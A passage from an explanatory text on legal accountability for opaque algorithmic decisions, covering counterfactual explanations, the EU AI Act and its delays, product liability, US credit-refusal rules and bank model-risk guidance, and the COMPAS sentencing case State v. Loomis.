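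So a bank can't comply by sending a customer the weights of its neural network or the equations of a large Bayesian model. Someone still has to write an explanation, though a traceable model makes it easier to write a true one.

Companies also can't refuse disclosure outright by claiming that the formula is a trade secret. The Court of Justice's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release about the judgment, says that a company that makes this claim must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The New Jersey judges in Pickett's case also ordered disclosure under conditions, but there the defence could examine the code itself.

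The judges added that it might be enough to tell a customer how much the result would have changed if facts about her had been different. A bank can find this out with any network by changing her application and running the network again. The answer comes from the model itself, unlike the misleading explanations that the law students saw.

### Whether one "what if" is enough to contest a decision

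A statement such as "we would have approved your loan if you earned $5,000 more" is called a counterfactual explanation. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, argue that one such explanation is rarely enough to contest a decision. They distinguish contesting a past decision from finding out how to get a better result next time, which other researchers call recourse. Learning that she should earn more helps an applicant prepare for her next application, but it doesn't show her whether the refusal was fair.

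Many such statements are usually true at once, and the company chooses which to give. The same applicant might also have got the loan if she were white, but a company that wants to avoid a complaint can mention only her income. The number of possibilities to check grows quickly with the number of traits, because a model might reject someone for a combination, such as being neither white nor a man, even if changing either trait alone would make no difference. Three such traits, each with one alternative, give seven combinations to test, and ten give 1,023.

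Even the right counterfactual may not be enough to contest a decision. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, failed to get low-skilled service jobs after taking personality tests. If he had learned that a higher test score would have got him an interview, he would still have had to show that his disorder had lowered the score and didn't affect his work. He had reports from earlier jobs to support him, but another applicant might not.

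In another of their examples, a hospital's model predicts that a vegan is at high risk of chronic fatigue, but would not predict this if he ate meat. The pattern is reasonable, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But he has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. He can use the counterfactual to argue that the model is wrong about him, but only if he knows these medical facts.

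Counterfactuals are also a poor way to find clerical errors. If a bank has recorded a mortgage applicant's debts incorrectly, it would be simpler to show her the record and ask whether it is right, which requires no insight into the model.

Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model several questions of their own, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the subject. The number of questions would have to be limited, because someone who asked enough of them might reconstruct the model or learn private information about other people. Case workers also cost money. Huang and Grote don't claim that every institution should adopt the scheme, and they leave open how much cost is acceptable.

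Their argument makes the judges' suggestion in CK's case look too generous to companies. The Court of Justice said that the main purpose of an explanation is to let people contest the decision, and a single counterfactual chosen by the company may not let them do that. A readable model would help more, because a case worker with a points table can work out the effect of any change without asking the company.

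### The AI Act's delayed duties

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, adds duties for uses that it classes as high-risk. These include assessing a person's creditworthiness and choosing job applicants. The main duties that bear on accountability are:

- **Logging.** The system must record events automatically, and the companies that supply and use it must normally keep the logs for at least six months.
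- **Transparency.** The supplier must design the system so that the organisation using it can interpret its output, and must provide instructions that state its accuracy and limits.
- **Human oversight.** The people who supervise the system must have the training and authority to do so. They must be able to override or stop it, and must know that people tend to rely on machines too much.
- **Explanation.** People whom a decision seriously affects can ask the organisation that made it what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were.

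The right to an explanation covers decisions that a person makes with a system's help, whereas CK's case concerned a decision made by a machine alone. The Court of Justice had already narrowed this gap in 2023, when it held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily.

None of these duties bans opaque models. An inquiry can use the logs to establish what happened, and the oversight rules to help judge whether the organisation acted reasonably. The transparency duty comes closest to requiring traceability, but a supplier might argue that a tested network with clear instructions meets it. The oversight duty could also create more moral crumple zones if companies name a supervisor who lacks the time and evidence to disagree.

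The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delays most of these duties, citing late technical standards and national authorities that were not ready. The obligations for high-risk uses such as credit scoring now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Those for AI built into regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The original date for most of these obligations was 2 August 2026. The law also weakens a duty on staff training. Companies had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now have to take measures to support that understanding.

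COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* points out that some transparency duties did begin in August 2026. They mostly require companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system or looking at AI-generated material, which doesn't help someone refused credit understand why. That person therefore has to rely mainly on data protection law today. The AI Act would never apply to the watch officer's network, because the Act excludes systems that exist only for military use.

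### Compensation when nobody can explain the fault

Under European product liability law, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the product uses an opaque network, she may have to prove something that even its developers don't know.

The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes it easier for an injured person to prove that a product was defective. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product. Suppose a program harms a patient by recommending the wrong dose of insulin. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product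 was defective.

The court must also presume a defect, or its link to her injury, if she shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure. The company can try to prove otherwise, which will be easier if it kept good test records and logs. A company that can't explain its own product may not be able to do so. The directive therefore shifts part of the burden of opacity from the injured person to the company that chose the opaque model.

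The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so a customer whom a bank wrongly refused couldn't claim under it. Companies may also escape liability by showing that the scientific knowledge of the time wasn't enough to discover the defect, in countries that allow this defence. The European Commission had proposed a separate law to help people sue over harm from careless use of AI, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

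### Credit refusals and bank models in the United States

American lenders have had to explain credit refusals since long before deep learning. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a rejected applicant to the specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender can't just tell the applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score.

A lender that uses a points table can easily give an applicant reasons for its decision. The official commentary on Regulation B suggests finding the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average. If she got 10 points for her payment history, where the average is 30, and 5 for her time in her job, where the average is 10, the lender should list payment history first. A network has no points to compare, so a lender would probably use an attribution method such as Shapley values. Those values can depend on how an analyst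 fills in missing inputs, so two honest lenders with the same network might give the same applicant different reasons.

The rule protects only the person who asks about her own refusal. Someone inside the bank has to test whether its model is sound in general. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other regulators on 17 April, describes how banks should do that. It replaces guidance from 2011 and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

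The guidance recommends that banks document a model's design and assumptions, compare its outputs with actual outcomes, and keep checking it while it is in use. It also calls for "effective challenge", which means criticism from independent experts with enough standing in the bank to get a model changed. A bank that buys a model should validate it even if the seller keeps the code secret. An inquiry would need records of this work to judge whether a bank acted reasonably.

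The regulators say that for some models, measures of interpretability or comparisons with other models may be more practical than evaluating the underlying theory. They don't insist on traceability, so a bank could defend a deep network mainly by its test results, as a reliabilist would.

The guidance also provides little accountability. The Federal Reserve says the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it, though they can still act against illegal or unsafe practices. It doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents, which it describes as new and changing fast. The OCC, which regulates national banks, announced the same guidance to their chief executives in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026).

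### A secret score in a criminal sentence

Borrowers in America have a firmer right to reasons than Eric Loomis had when a Wisconsin judge sentenced him to prison. Loomis pleaded guilty in 2013 to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors said he had also driven the car during a shooting, which he denied. A report to the judge included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned the scores when he ruled out probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years.

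In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge his COMPAS scores because the company that made the software kept its method secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal and noted that he could check his answers to the questionnaire and the public records behind the scores. Those checks would have let him find a mistake about his past, but not find out whether the formula gave too much weight to his age.

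The court allowed judges to go on using COMPAS, but not to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. A judge also has to give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Every report with a COMPAS score must warn the judge, among other things, that:

- the company has not disclosed how it calculates the scores
- the scores describe groups of offenders and can't identify a particular person who will reoffend
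- nobody had yet completed a study to check the tool on Wisconsin's population
- some studies had raised the question of whether it rates minority offenders as higher risk than it should.

A judge can learn from these warnings to be cautious, but not how to adjust a particular score. In the skin cancer experiment, people who learned about an AI's weaknesses in advance assessed it little better than those who didn't. Judges are trained to weigh evidence, so they might do better. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but complained that the court had repeatedly asked how COMPAS worked and received few answers.

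The company chose to keep the formula secret, but publishing it might not have helped Loomis. The sentencing judge later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores, and the Supreme Court accepted this. When a judge can say that, a defendant may be unable to change the decision even by proving that his score was wrong.
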